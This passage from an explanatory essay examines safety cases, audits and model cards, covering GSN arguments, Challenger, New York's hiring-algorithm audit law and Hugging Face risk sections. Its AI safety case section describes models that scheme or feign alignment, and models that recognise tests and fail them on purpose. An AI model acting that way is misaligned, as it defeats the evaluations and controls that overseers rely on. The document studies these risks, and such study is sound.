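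The effect of safety cases on accidents is difficult to measure because serious accidents are rare and the industries that require safety cases also have inspectors, training and engineering standards. The Nimrod had both a bad safety case and a fatal design flaw. To estimate the effect of the format, researchers would also need to know how often safety cases led engineers to fix such flaws, but there are no public inquiries into those successes.

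Testing reviewers should be easier. A researcher could plant known errors in a GSN safety case, such as a circular argument, irrelevant evidence or a missing hazard, and count how many of each kind reviewers catch. A second group could review the same material in prose. Comparing the groups would show whether GSN helps people see bad reasoning or mainly impresses them. Kelly warns that complex diagrams can "dazzle" people into overconfidence, and Haddon-Cave describes GSN drawings that were yards long. These are informed impressions, and other experienced people believe the diagrams make arguments easier to criticise.

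Some researchers would rather have reviewers calculate how confident they should be in the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or a historical study. A number could even do harm if it made a weak argument look precise.

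### Safety cases for AI

In 2024, two groups of researchers, one led by Clymer and the other by Buhl, proposed using safety cases for the most capable AI models, citing their use in established industries. Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes three kinds of argument that researchers commonly distinguish. An inability argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. An alignment argument is that the model would not try.

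Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in 2024. The developer describes ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to stand in for each one, and uses the results to argue that the model lacks the necessary skills. Like the pressure cooker's safety case, this argument divides a broad claim according to dangers that somebody has already described. If nobody has described a kind of attack, the developer doesn't test for it, and the finished argument doesn't show that it was left out.

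Critics have found more specific weaknesses in the template. One of its claims is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines another claim, that incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. There is a defeater, or reason for doubt, against the evidence for this claim, and Goemans and colleagues do not explain whether a developer should remove the doubt or accept it as a remaining risk. If the doubt is serious and nobody can remove it, the top claim fails.

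A template is only a starting point, and a developer using it would have to settle such questions. These criticisms also show a strength of the format. The claim about monitoring is definite enough for a reader to see how much it requires, which might not be true of a paragraph promising "robust monitoring".

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers borrowed the name and basic idea of a safety case but left out much of the engineering behind it. Established industries build up a safety case from the first design decisions until they retire the system, whereas AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. A developer that only tests a finished model can say little about how its training data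 or methods made the danger more or less likely.

The choice of top claim also affects what people examine. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's wrongly specified goal, already a recognised hazard, would then count only once the expected damage is large enough, and who would decide. If a safety case covers nothing below the threshold, the people writing it have little reason to examine a wrong goal whose effects are still small, although it may be easier to correct at that stage.

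Their own sketch of a better safety case has a similar limit, because a reader could not tell from the diagram whether a danger was missing. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it by examining two dangers: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also add evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring, which is a clear improvement, and they meant the sketch only as an illustration.

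The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the whole system. It places the particular dangers of advanced models inside a wider safety case that also covers the people and setting around the model. The case can therefore include interaction failures, since an answer that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another. As with any safety case, the people writing it would still have to identify the interactions.

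### When a model is no longer unable

An inability argument is attractive because the developer does not have to establish what goals a model has, or whether it would behave differently when nobody was watching, which is very hard to do. If the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, it is safe in that respect whether it is well-meaning or hostile. The developer can therefore finish the safety case without examining the model's goals at all.

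Even for a weak model, the argument depends on having chosen the right abilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* discusses an example safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One branch was an argument that such harm could not arise because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. But that branch did not show that every route to harm required both abilities. The complete safety case addressed this weakness by separating the routes and adding controls.

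A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers did not find the right instructions or tools, or because it recognised the test and failed on purpose. An inability argument therefore needs a further claim that the tests brought out the model's full ability, and that claim becomes harder to support as models get better at recognising tests.

Once a model can do the dangerous task, the developer needs a different argument, supported by evidence about safeguards, the model's behaviour when it has the chance to do harm, and how training shaped that behaviour. Evidence that an older model failed a hacking test does not help show that a newer one will refuse to hack. Feakins and colleagues note that some AI researchers treat arguments about an organisation's culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They suggest that these arguments are more relevant to powerful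 systems, because a developer that cannot fully inspect a model depends more on the care of the people who build and run it.

Some of this evidence exists. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest treating the remaining scheming as a risk the developer knowingly accepts. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the model has an opportunity to scheme and how much harm it could do. At a rate of 0.5%, a model would scheme 5,000 times in a million comparable situations. The tests also can't show how it would behave in situations nobody thought to create.

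Changing the argument is harder late in development. Kelly observes that writing a safety case after the design is final can force a choice between an expensive redesign, limits on how people use the system, and what he calls an "apologetic" safety case, which makes the best of whatever evidence is available. A developer that had argued its model was incapable of causing harm would face much the same choice if the finished model unexpectedly passed tests for dangerous capabilities. It could retrain the model, restrict access to it, or look for reasons why releasing it would be acceptable anyway.

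## How audits and organisations change what gets written

An engineer who writes a safety analysis usually knows that a regulator, a client or a company auditor will check it. The reviewer may have only a day or two on site and a list of documents to ask for, so the engineer soon learns what passes without questions.

Suppose a rule requires every building site to have a plan for keeping vehicles away from people on foot. An auditor can't watch the site for a year, but can ask for the plan and check that somebody signed it recently. The site manager learns that a complete, recently signed plan passes. After several good audits, head office may come to believe that the site keeps vehicles away from people, although nobody has checked whether the drivers follow the plan.

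### Three theories of the paper trail

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors increasingly checked an organisation's system for controlling its work, and looked less at the work itself, as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Organisations therefore had to produce records that an auditor could check. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff might keep the audit paperwork separate from their real work, which wastes time but doesn't affect their judgement, or the demands of the audit might change the work itself. Only the second would directly change what an engineer looks for.

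Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when a rule doesn't define success. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to prove that they complied, so they created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. Edelman used the term "symbolic compliance" for adopting the visible forms of a rule without achieving its purpose. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly accepted these policies, procedures and offices as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. They were most likely to do this when the people suing had little power, or when the judge had to rule on something about the employer that couldn't be observed directly.

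The safety of a complex system is also hard to observe, but courts may trust safety paperwork less than auditors do. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson told Kell that coroners and courts are "absolutely scathing" about training that misses the main hazards and forms that people sign without reading. This may be because coroners see the paperwork after somebody has died, while auditors have to judge it when everything still appears to work.

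Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) covers plans for events that organisations have little idea how to handle, such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" because they do more to reassure people than to guide a response. Hutchinson sees a similar problem at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010. The mine's ventilation plan supposedly followed the best Australian standards and listed sensible controls. It could not achieve its purpose in practice, but a manager who knew the plan existed might well have worried less about gas.

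On a site visit, James Kell, who used to run a construction company, met staff who proudly showed him folders of safety paperwork, while a raised deck outside had no handrail along its edge. Kell now sells an app that rewards safe behaviour, which is a reason to criticise paperwork, but anyone who went outside and looked could have seen that the deck was dangerous.

### Safety work and safety clutter

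Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" for activities, including paperwork, whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury. Organisations find it very hard to show that they have prevented injuries, so they offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan don't conclude that organisations should stop doing safety work, because one that did no visible safety work could not convince clients and regulators that it was doing enough, and might have to close.

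They divide safety work into four kinds, which the critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* summarises. Social work affirms that people value safety (a slogan on the building site, for example), demonstrated work proves it to outsiders (an audit), administrative work sets and follows rules (a vehicle plan), and physical work changes the workplace (a barrier). The post objects that none of the four describes real safety, which consists of helping people deal with risk. The objection is fair if the scheme is meant to define safety, but the scheme is still useful for asking where staff spend their time.

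Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds. They had more difficulty making physical changes inside the organisation, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The safety professionals often couldn't state the objective of a task they were doing. It is unsurprising that safety staff revise forms if they have the authority to do that but not to make physical changes such as moving a road.

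The forms also accumulate. RMIT, an Australian university, follows Rae and colleagues (2018) in defining "safety clutter" as procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. Clutter grows when two documents require the same thing, when organisations apply a rule for one dangerous job to all jobs, or when a procedure specifies far more than the job needs.

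AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that this continues partly because Australian construction companies could easily add a requirement, especially after an accident, but had trouble removing one. One safety coordinator described a generic old policy: "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now." Serious accidents often led to blanket rules that burdened people whose work did not involve the risk.

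A line that a company adds to a template after an accident may stay long after it has stopped being useful. An old requirement can also direct people to the wrong evidence. One example of what the researchers count as clutter is treating a site's total rate of recordable injuries as a reliable guide to its risk of serious ones.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015) connect this to the long-standing observation that bureaucracies' focus on hierarchy and numbers can work against their own aims. None of this shows how many accidents clutter causes. To find out, researchers would have to remove requirements at some sites and not others, then compare what workers noticed and how many got hurt.

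### When an analysis cannot find the danger

A safety activity can give people unjustified confidence. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness" and find it in both past accidents and everyday safety work. "Probative" means able to serve as proof, so it is useful to ask before an activity which possible results would change anyone's mind.

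The pre-job card, a short checklist that workers complete before starting a task, is a good example. Hutchinson describes a study by Jop Havinga and Andrew Rae at a large utility company, where workers often filled in the cards for the whole week in advance. The cards rarely changed what workers did. A card completed on Monday can't account for a new hazard on Thursday, such as a freshly dug trench.

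Much can depend on an audit's ability to fail a dangerous site. For example, suppose that one plant in ten has a serious hidden danger and that an auditor passes 95% of the sound plants.

| Share of dangerous plants that pass | Chance of danger before the audit | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.3% |

In the first row, the dangerous plants have paperwork almost as good as the sound ones, so a pass is only weak evidence that a plant is sound. The figures are invented, but real boards face this problem. A board told only that its plant passed does not know which row it is in, and may feel equally reassured in all three.

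Auditors can catch thin paperwork more easily than misleading paperwork. H2Tools' *Check-The-Box Safety Management System* describes a corporate audit at an industrial facility where hazard analyses for major process units ran to only ten pages of worksheets, many with blanks. Staff told the auditors that they had produced such documents mainly to get the task out of the way. Earlier internal auditors had written two-page memos. The blank fields helped the corporate auditors catch the problem. If staff had filled them with plausible sentences, the worksheets might have passed without anyone having thought harder about the hazards.

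### What auditors ask people to fix

In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions from one large organisation's internal audits to learn what safety audits lead to. An auditor writes a corrective action to tell the organisation what to put right. In its show notes for an interview about the research, the podcast The Safety of Work describes the connection between the audits and physical safety improvements as weak.

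The auditors were good at checking whether a plan existed and whether somebody had signed it recently. But Hutchinson told Kell that audits almost never dealt directly with the source of harm, even when they were supposed to cover the most serious risks. In an audit about people being crushed, the auditors examined the vehicle management plan, and in one about falls, they examined the permit for working at heights. The auditors' recommendations were often superficial.

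Some auditors reply that their job is to check documents, and that site inspections exist to check the work. Hutchinson accepts this as long as everybody knows it, but it becomes a problem when directors believe that an audit has tested whether the controls work. Hutchinson suggests asking directors what they think their audits do, which would take little effort and might be revealing.

An organisation may also need the document for reasons unrelated to the danger. A builder often can't start on a site until the client has received an emergency plan. Hutchinson calls such a plan an "enabling device" because it lets the work go ahead. The work can start whether the builder learned a great deal from writing the plan or copied the last one.

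In later interviews, auditors were as critical of the system as anyone else. They described companies that staged the visit and chose what the auditor would see. Some sites stopped work while the auditor was there. An auditor with two days and little knowledge of the work may know that something is wrong and still have to accept a document because it technically meets the requirement.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, approached the question from the other end. They analysed 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could or should have done, and grouped nine failings into four kinds:

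- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about what the audit was for or what it covered.
- Auditors concentrated on paperwork, or missed a threat entirely while praising the organisation's performance.

We can't tell from these reports how often audits fail, because the researchers looked only at places that had accidents. If an audit led someone to fix a valve and no accident followed, it would not appear. Hutchinson looked through thousands of reports and found only about 58 that mentioned audits. Audits may have had little to do with the other accidents, or the investigators may not have thought to ask about audits.

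### Challenger and the Critical Items List

NASA's engineers had already written down the danger that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which suggests that missing template fields are not the main problem. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal.

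NASA used its FMEAs to compile a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. According to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, NASA first listed the solid rocket booster joint as having a backup, because the second O-ring would hold if the first failed. Tests then showed that pressure inside the booster could bend the joint enough for the second ring to stop sealing. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as a single failure point and listed the possible effect as the loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew.

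The shuttle's design rules required a backup for such a part, so managers needed a waiver to keep flying, which they approved in March 1983. Some managers and engineers still believed the second ring would work in most conditions, although the official entry no longer listed it as a backup. After worse damage to a seal on a flight in April 1985, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a formal constraint on further launches. The booster project manager waived the constraint for six launches in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials who approved that flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

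The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers mostly followed the rules. O-ring damage first appeared on the shuttle's second flight. Engineers analysed it, found reasons to think the seal had enough margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. When the shuttle came back safely, they came to expect the damage, and the next case looked less alarming. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On this account, the review process helped people get used to a warning in an orderly way. The critical items list also contained hundreds of other entries, so being listed did not mark the joint as unusual.

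The entry did not contain everything that mattered. It concerned the way the joint moved under pressure, whereas the argument on the night before the launch was about cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, and their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the evidence. The discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both cool and warm weather. The Commission added the flights without damage:

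| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

An analyst can miss a pattern like this in a record that lists only failures, because seeing it also requires knowing when the part worked. Nobody had mandated those charts, so they are not evidence against a particular template, but an FMEA worksheet also has no row for successes.

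So the list partly did what its designers intended. Analysts noticed a deadly weakness in the joint, gave it the highest severity rating and told managers that the joint had no reliable backup. A better form might have led them to consider temperature sooner, but it could hardly have produced a more alarming rating.

The same gap between noticing and acting appears in more ordinary settings. DOL Office of Inspector General (2017) audited what happened after government inspectors cited employers for safety or health violations in the 2015 financial year. For an estimated 12,808 of these violations (16%), the US Department of Labor's safety agency had not ensured that the employer took adequate and timely action. Employers may have corrected some of them anyway, but the agency could not be sure.

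HSM's trade-press article *Why safety audits fail* gives two deadlier examples. Five years before the Piper Alpha disaster, an audit had covered the practice of leaving the platform's fire pumps on manual control. The pumps were on manual on the night of the explosion, and the crew could not reach the controls to start them. Federal auditors had asked for working fire extinguishers and emergency tools on New Jersey Transit trains, but these were still missing from a train that crashed in 2016, killing one person. Auditors had already covered both problems, so a longer hazard worksheet would not have helped.

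### New York's law on hiring algorithms

These problems also arise in AI regulation, for example under New York City's Local Law 144. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. Enforcement began in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have had the tool audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify the people being screened.

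The audit has one central number, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

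The ratio can expose a large difference that an employer hadn't noticed. But City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) does not require ratios for age or disability, and it lets an auditor omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose applicants at random would usually get a ratio close to 1.

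For tools that give each applicant a score, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. This can hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, of whom 18 are men and two are women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. An auditor could also calculate this figure, but the form does not require it.

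In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe meeting some of these limits when they built software to carry out the audits. The problems they list with the law include the choice of demographic groups, the impact ratios themselves and the reliability of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law largely leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can use that freedom to investigate more widely, but a client who needs only the required numbers has little reason to pay for the extra work.

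Many employers published no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate study that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

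The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated the groups fairly evenly by this measure, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion could also explain the high ratios. An employer with a bad result could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law doesn't cover it. The published audits could therefore make hiring algorithms look fairer than they are, even if every audit was accurate.

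The New York State Comptroller later found that the city had trouble telling the difference too. Its December 2025 audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where city staff had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who don't know a tool screened them are also unlikely to complain.

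Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did not review bias audits adequately, did little to look for violations on its own initiative, and has agreed to most of the state's recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more bias audits, but it would not add age or disability to them or change how the ratio treats the highest scorers unless the city also changed the rules.

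### What audits do well

Most of the people who study bad audits don't want to abolish them. Hutchinson, who began the research after an infuriating encounter with an auditor, now thinks that audits probably do more good than harm. The British Safety Council's *Health and safety auditing friend or foe* argues that regular audits give organisations data for setting goals and often improve productivity. This is the council's view, not a measurement, but a firm with no emergency plan would plausibly gain something from having to write one, even a dull one. Kell is critical of safety paperwork, but three months of preparing for an information security audit led to a number of important changes at Kell's start-up.

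The strongest evidence comes from workplace inspections. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones that the state had not picked, and the cost of injuries fell by about 26%. The result shows that outside scrutiny can make people safer, and it supports Hutchinson's advice to examine the danger itself where possible. It doesn't show that checking a file would have the same effect, because these inspectors could look at machines and fine employers for what they saw. In a 2020 session published as Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, Provan and Rae asked Australian inspectors what evidence they had that regulating management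 systems affects work on the front line.

Paperwork also helps investigators after an accident. Signed documents let the Rogers Commission establish when NASA learned that the joint had no reliable backup and who had waived the launch constraint. The Nimrod inquiry had a hazard log with an entry still marked "Open". Without such records, a manager could more easily claim that nobody had known. The prospect of having to explain a signature may make some people more careful when they sign and lead others to write less down.

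Using the same document for analysis and accountability can discourage engineers from recording their doubts. An engineer who suspects a problem but can't prove it has to decide whether to record the suspicion where an auditor, a client's lawyer or a future inquiry may read it. If the form has no field for it, the engineer can leave it out without breaking any rule.

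## What developers write in model cards and system cards

Companies keep most of their completed safety analyses private, so researchers can seldom compare many at once. But developers publish model cards with their models, and Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers have counted which fields developers fill in and which dangers they mention.

### The fields of a model card

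In 2019, when developers mostly compared models by their performance on a whole test dataset, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card. They wanted developers to report how well a model worked for different groups of people, and to think about its ethical effects before anyone used it for important decisions. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes the card's nine sections. The table lists them beside the closest parts of the default template in Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*.

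| Section in the 2019 proposal | What the developer enters | Closest part of Hugging Face's template |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Date, version, type, licence, contact | Model Details |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope | Uses (direct, downstream and out-of-scope) |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that affect performance | Evaluation: factors |
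| Metrics | How the developer measured performance | Evaluation: metrics |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Evaluation: testing data |
| Training data | The data, or at least how it is spread over groups | Training Details |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Evaluation: results |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks, steps to reduce them | Bias, Risks, and Limitations |
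| Caveats and recommendations | Concerns that the other sections do not cover | Recommendations |

The fairness software package mlr3fairness includes a version of the 2019 card with five subheadings under ethics: data, human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and use cases. Hugging Face adds fields for carbon emissions, computing equipment and starter code, and an optional field for tests of child safety, privacy, violence and nonconsensual sexual images.

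Both forms have room for almost any danger. Hugging Face defines a bias as a stereotype or uneven performance for some groups, a limitation as a likely and addressable failure mode, and a risk as "a socially-relevant issue that the model might cause". A developer could enter an interaction failure or a goal-directed failure as a risk, but no field mentions either. The template does have an optional field called "Model Architecture and Objective", where a developer would naturally enter the training objective, such as predicting the next word. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to pursue something else would have to raise it unprompted.

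Hugging Face recommends that several people fill in the model card. The person who trained the model should help with limitations, and someone who understands how technology affects society, such as a lawyer or sociologist, should write about bias and risks. One person may do both, and a hobbyist who uploads a model probably has to.

Developers can also ignore the template. Bhat and colleagues note that Hugging Face does not check a card's content or structure before publication. The template is therefore a default rather than a mandate, so its effects may differ from those of a form that a regulator can reject.

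### Mostly empty risk sections

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, then used a language model to extract individual risks.

| | Cards | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 | 13.9% |
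| Cards with something substantive in that section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards left after removing copies of the same text | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Of the 54,448 cards with nothing substantive in the risk section, 52,983 still had the template's default request for details. Others referred readers to a different card.

Copying a section can be reasonable. Many developers start from another developer's model and train it a little further, and the new model may well share the original's weaknesses. But further training can also change how a model behaves, and a copied section can't describe those changes.

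Developers of popular models are more likely to write about risks and limitations. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from an earlier snapshot in which 39% of the 100 most downloaded models had a section on them, compared with 17% of all models with cards. Limitations sections also tend to be fairly long when developers complete them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an average of 161 words in the top 1,000 cards, among the highest for any section. Starting the section seems to be the difficult part. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, a small group of people who work with models ranked the sections on uses and on limitations and risks as the hardest to write.

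Developers may complete a section of a model card and still say little in it. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 model documents for 22 kinds of information. The sample included 28 company cards and 30 documents whose writers did not claim to follow the model card format. Only four kinds of information appeared in more than half of the documents. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described how the developer had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements. In one company's ethics section, the developers wrote only that they had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Leaving it out may not be enough, because a model can often infer a person's race or sex from other information.

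Bhat and colleagues also found a much better card, for an Nvidia model that detects people, bags and faces in photographs. According to the card, the model may perform poorly on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes. A buyer could act on each of these warnings, and an FMEA handles this kind of fault well.

More recent cards have the same imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Developers often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

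### What the completed sections mention

The 9,668 cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats. Rao and colleagues sorted these into seven categories and did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
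| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

About half of the incidents fall into the two categories that developers mention most, so developers' attention is not badly misplaced. Some entries are very specific, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes). Others, such as "makes mistakes", would apply to any model.

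Malicious use shows the largest shortfall. Developers mentioned it about 1,500 times, so at most about 15% of the cards with any risk content included it. In the incident database, the most common form is fraud and targeted manipulation, such as a deepfake video that criminals used to cheat immigrants in Canada. This harm can occur even when a video generator works as intended, because it comes from how somebody uses the convincing face the model produces. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which comes close to describing this danger but gives readers little idea of what to prevent.

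Hugging Face's template has a field for out-of-scope use, so a missing field can't explain the shortfall. The field's wording may be part of the problem. Its instructions describe misuse as using the model "in a way it will not work for", which suggests asking a chatbot for medical advice more readily than using it to commit fraud successfully. The section's overview mentions misuse more generally, so a developer who thought of fraud could still enter it there.

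The percentages also exaggerate the gap somewhat because they must add up to 100%, so a developer who lists four kinds of bias lowers the share of every other risk. News reports mostly concern finished products, while many models on Hugging Face are small components that would be of little use to a criminal. Rao and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap, that malicious use depends on human behaviour, which is hard for developers to foresee. Academic researchers came closer, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks in a large repository of their work, compared with 22% of the incidents.

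Under 1% of developers' mentions concerned an AI pursuing its own goals. The share of recorded incidents was also under 1%, or at most eight of 869, so the low share of mentions is not strong evidence that templates hide goal-directed failures. If developers should write about the harms that have happened, they gave this one roughly the attention it deserved. Many of the models, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative, could hardly have pursued a goal and did not need a warning that they might resist their owners.

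The comparison is less informative about the most capable models. The incident data end in January 2025, and counting incidents gives a rare but very serious incident no extra weight. The category is also so small that sorting errors matter. Rao and colleagues checked their catalogue by hand and found that less than 1% of its entries were misplaced, but the category itself holds less than 1% of the entries, so those errors could be a large fraction of it.

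### Did the heading cause the focus on bias?

The heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" in Hugging Face's template puts bias first, and developers mention bias most. The order could have influenced them, much as the branches on a printed fault tree influenced which causes people considered. A change in the template offers a rough test of whether it did.

Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* introduced an updated template in 2022. Before then, according to Hugging Face's *User Studies*, cards often had subsections on "Limitations and Bias" but seldom any on "Risks". The new template's designers drew partly on the card for Bloom, a language model released in July 2022, so the template can hardly be much older than that. Rao and colleagues compared their 2024 collection with a snapshot of cards up to October 2022. The snapshot must therefore consist mainly of cards that predate the new template,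 while the 2024 collection includes many written after it.

The contents changed in the same direction as the heading. In 2022, when the usual heading named limitations first, system failures and limitations were the largest category. By 2024, discrimination and toxicity had overtaken them.

There are several other explanations, and the snapshots can't separate them:

- The old heading already mentioned bias, so the new one changed the order and added "Risks" but did not introduce the subject.
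- The models changed. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* shows activity rising sharply around September and October 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion was new. More models now handle images and sound, which bring their own risks.
- Developers did not write all of the text themselves. Hugging Face's card-making tool offers ready-made wording for the risk section, based on text from popular cards. In *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, a program called giskard-bot offers a developer a section that it has generated from an automatic scan.
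- The first catalogue was small, with 474 distinct risks from 322 cards, so a few developers could have shifted its percentages.

Among other categories, the share for malicious use rose fourfold, the share for privacy and security rose sixfold, and the share for misinformation fell by about two thirds. Adding the word "Risks" might have encouraged the two increases, but it doesn't explain the decrease. Rao and colleagues think the increases more likely came from the growth of models that handle images and sound.

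The template's effect on empty sections is clearer. Fewer than one in ten risk sections lacked real content in 2022, compared with 85% in 2024. Developers who added a risk heading by hand usually had something to write under it, but the template includes the heading by default, even when they haven't thought about risk.

Rao and colleagues report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%, but most of those sections were empty by 2024. The share with real content in that section fell from between 13% and 16% (they give two different totals for 2022) to 2.1%. The template probably didn't cause most of this fall. The number of cards grew fourteenfold while the number with real content only about doubled, which suggests that many people began uploading models quickly and with little documentation.

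Hugging Face could test the effect of the heading with little effort by randomly giving each new card one of two versions, with either bias or limitations first. If the order matters, developers who have similar models but get different versions should write about different things.

### Asking engineers to think about ethics

A few researchers have tested prompts directly, with small numbers of people. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately troubling assignment. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 sample photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. They had about 25 minutes to make a plan while thinking aloud.

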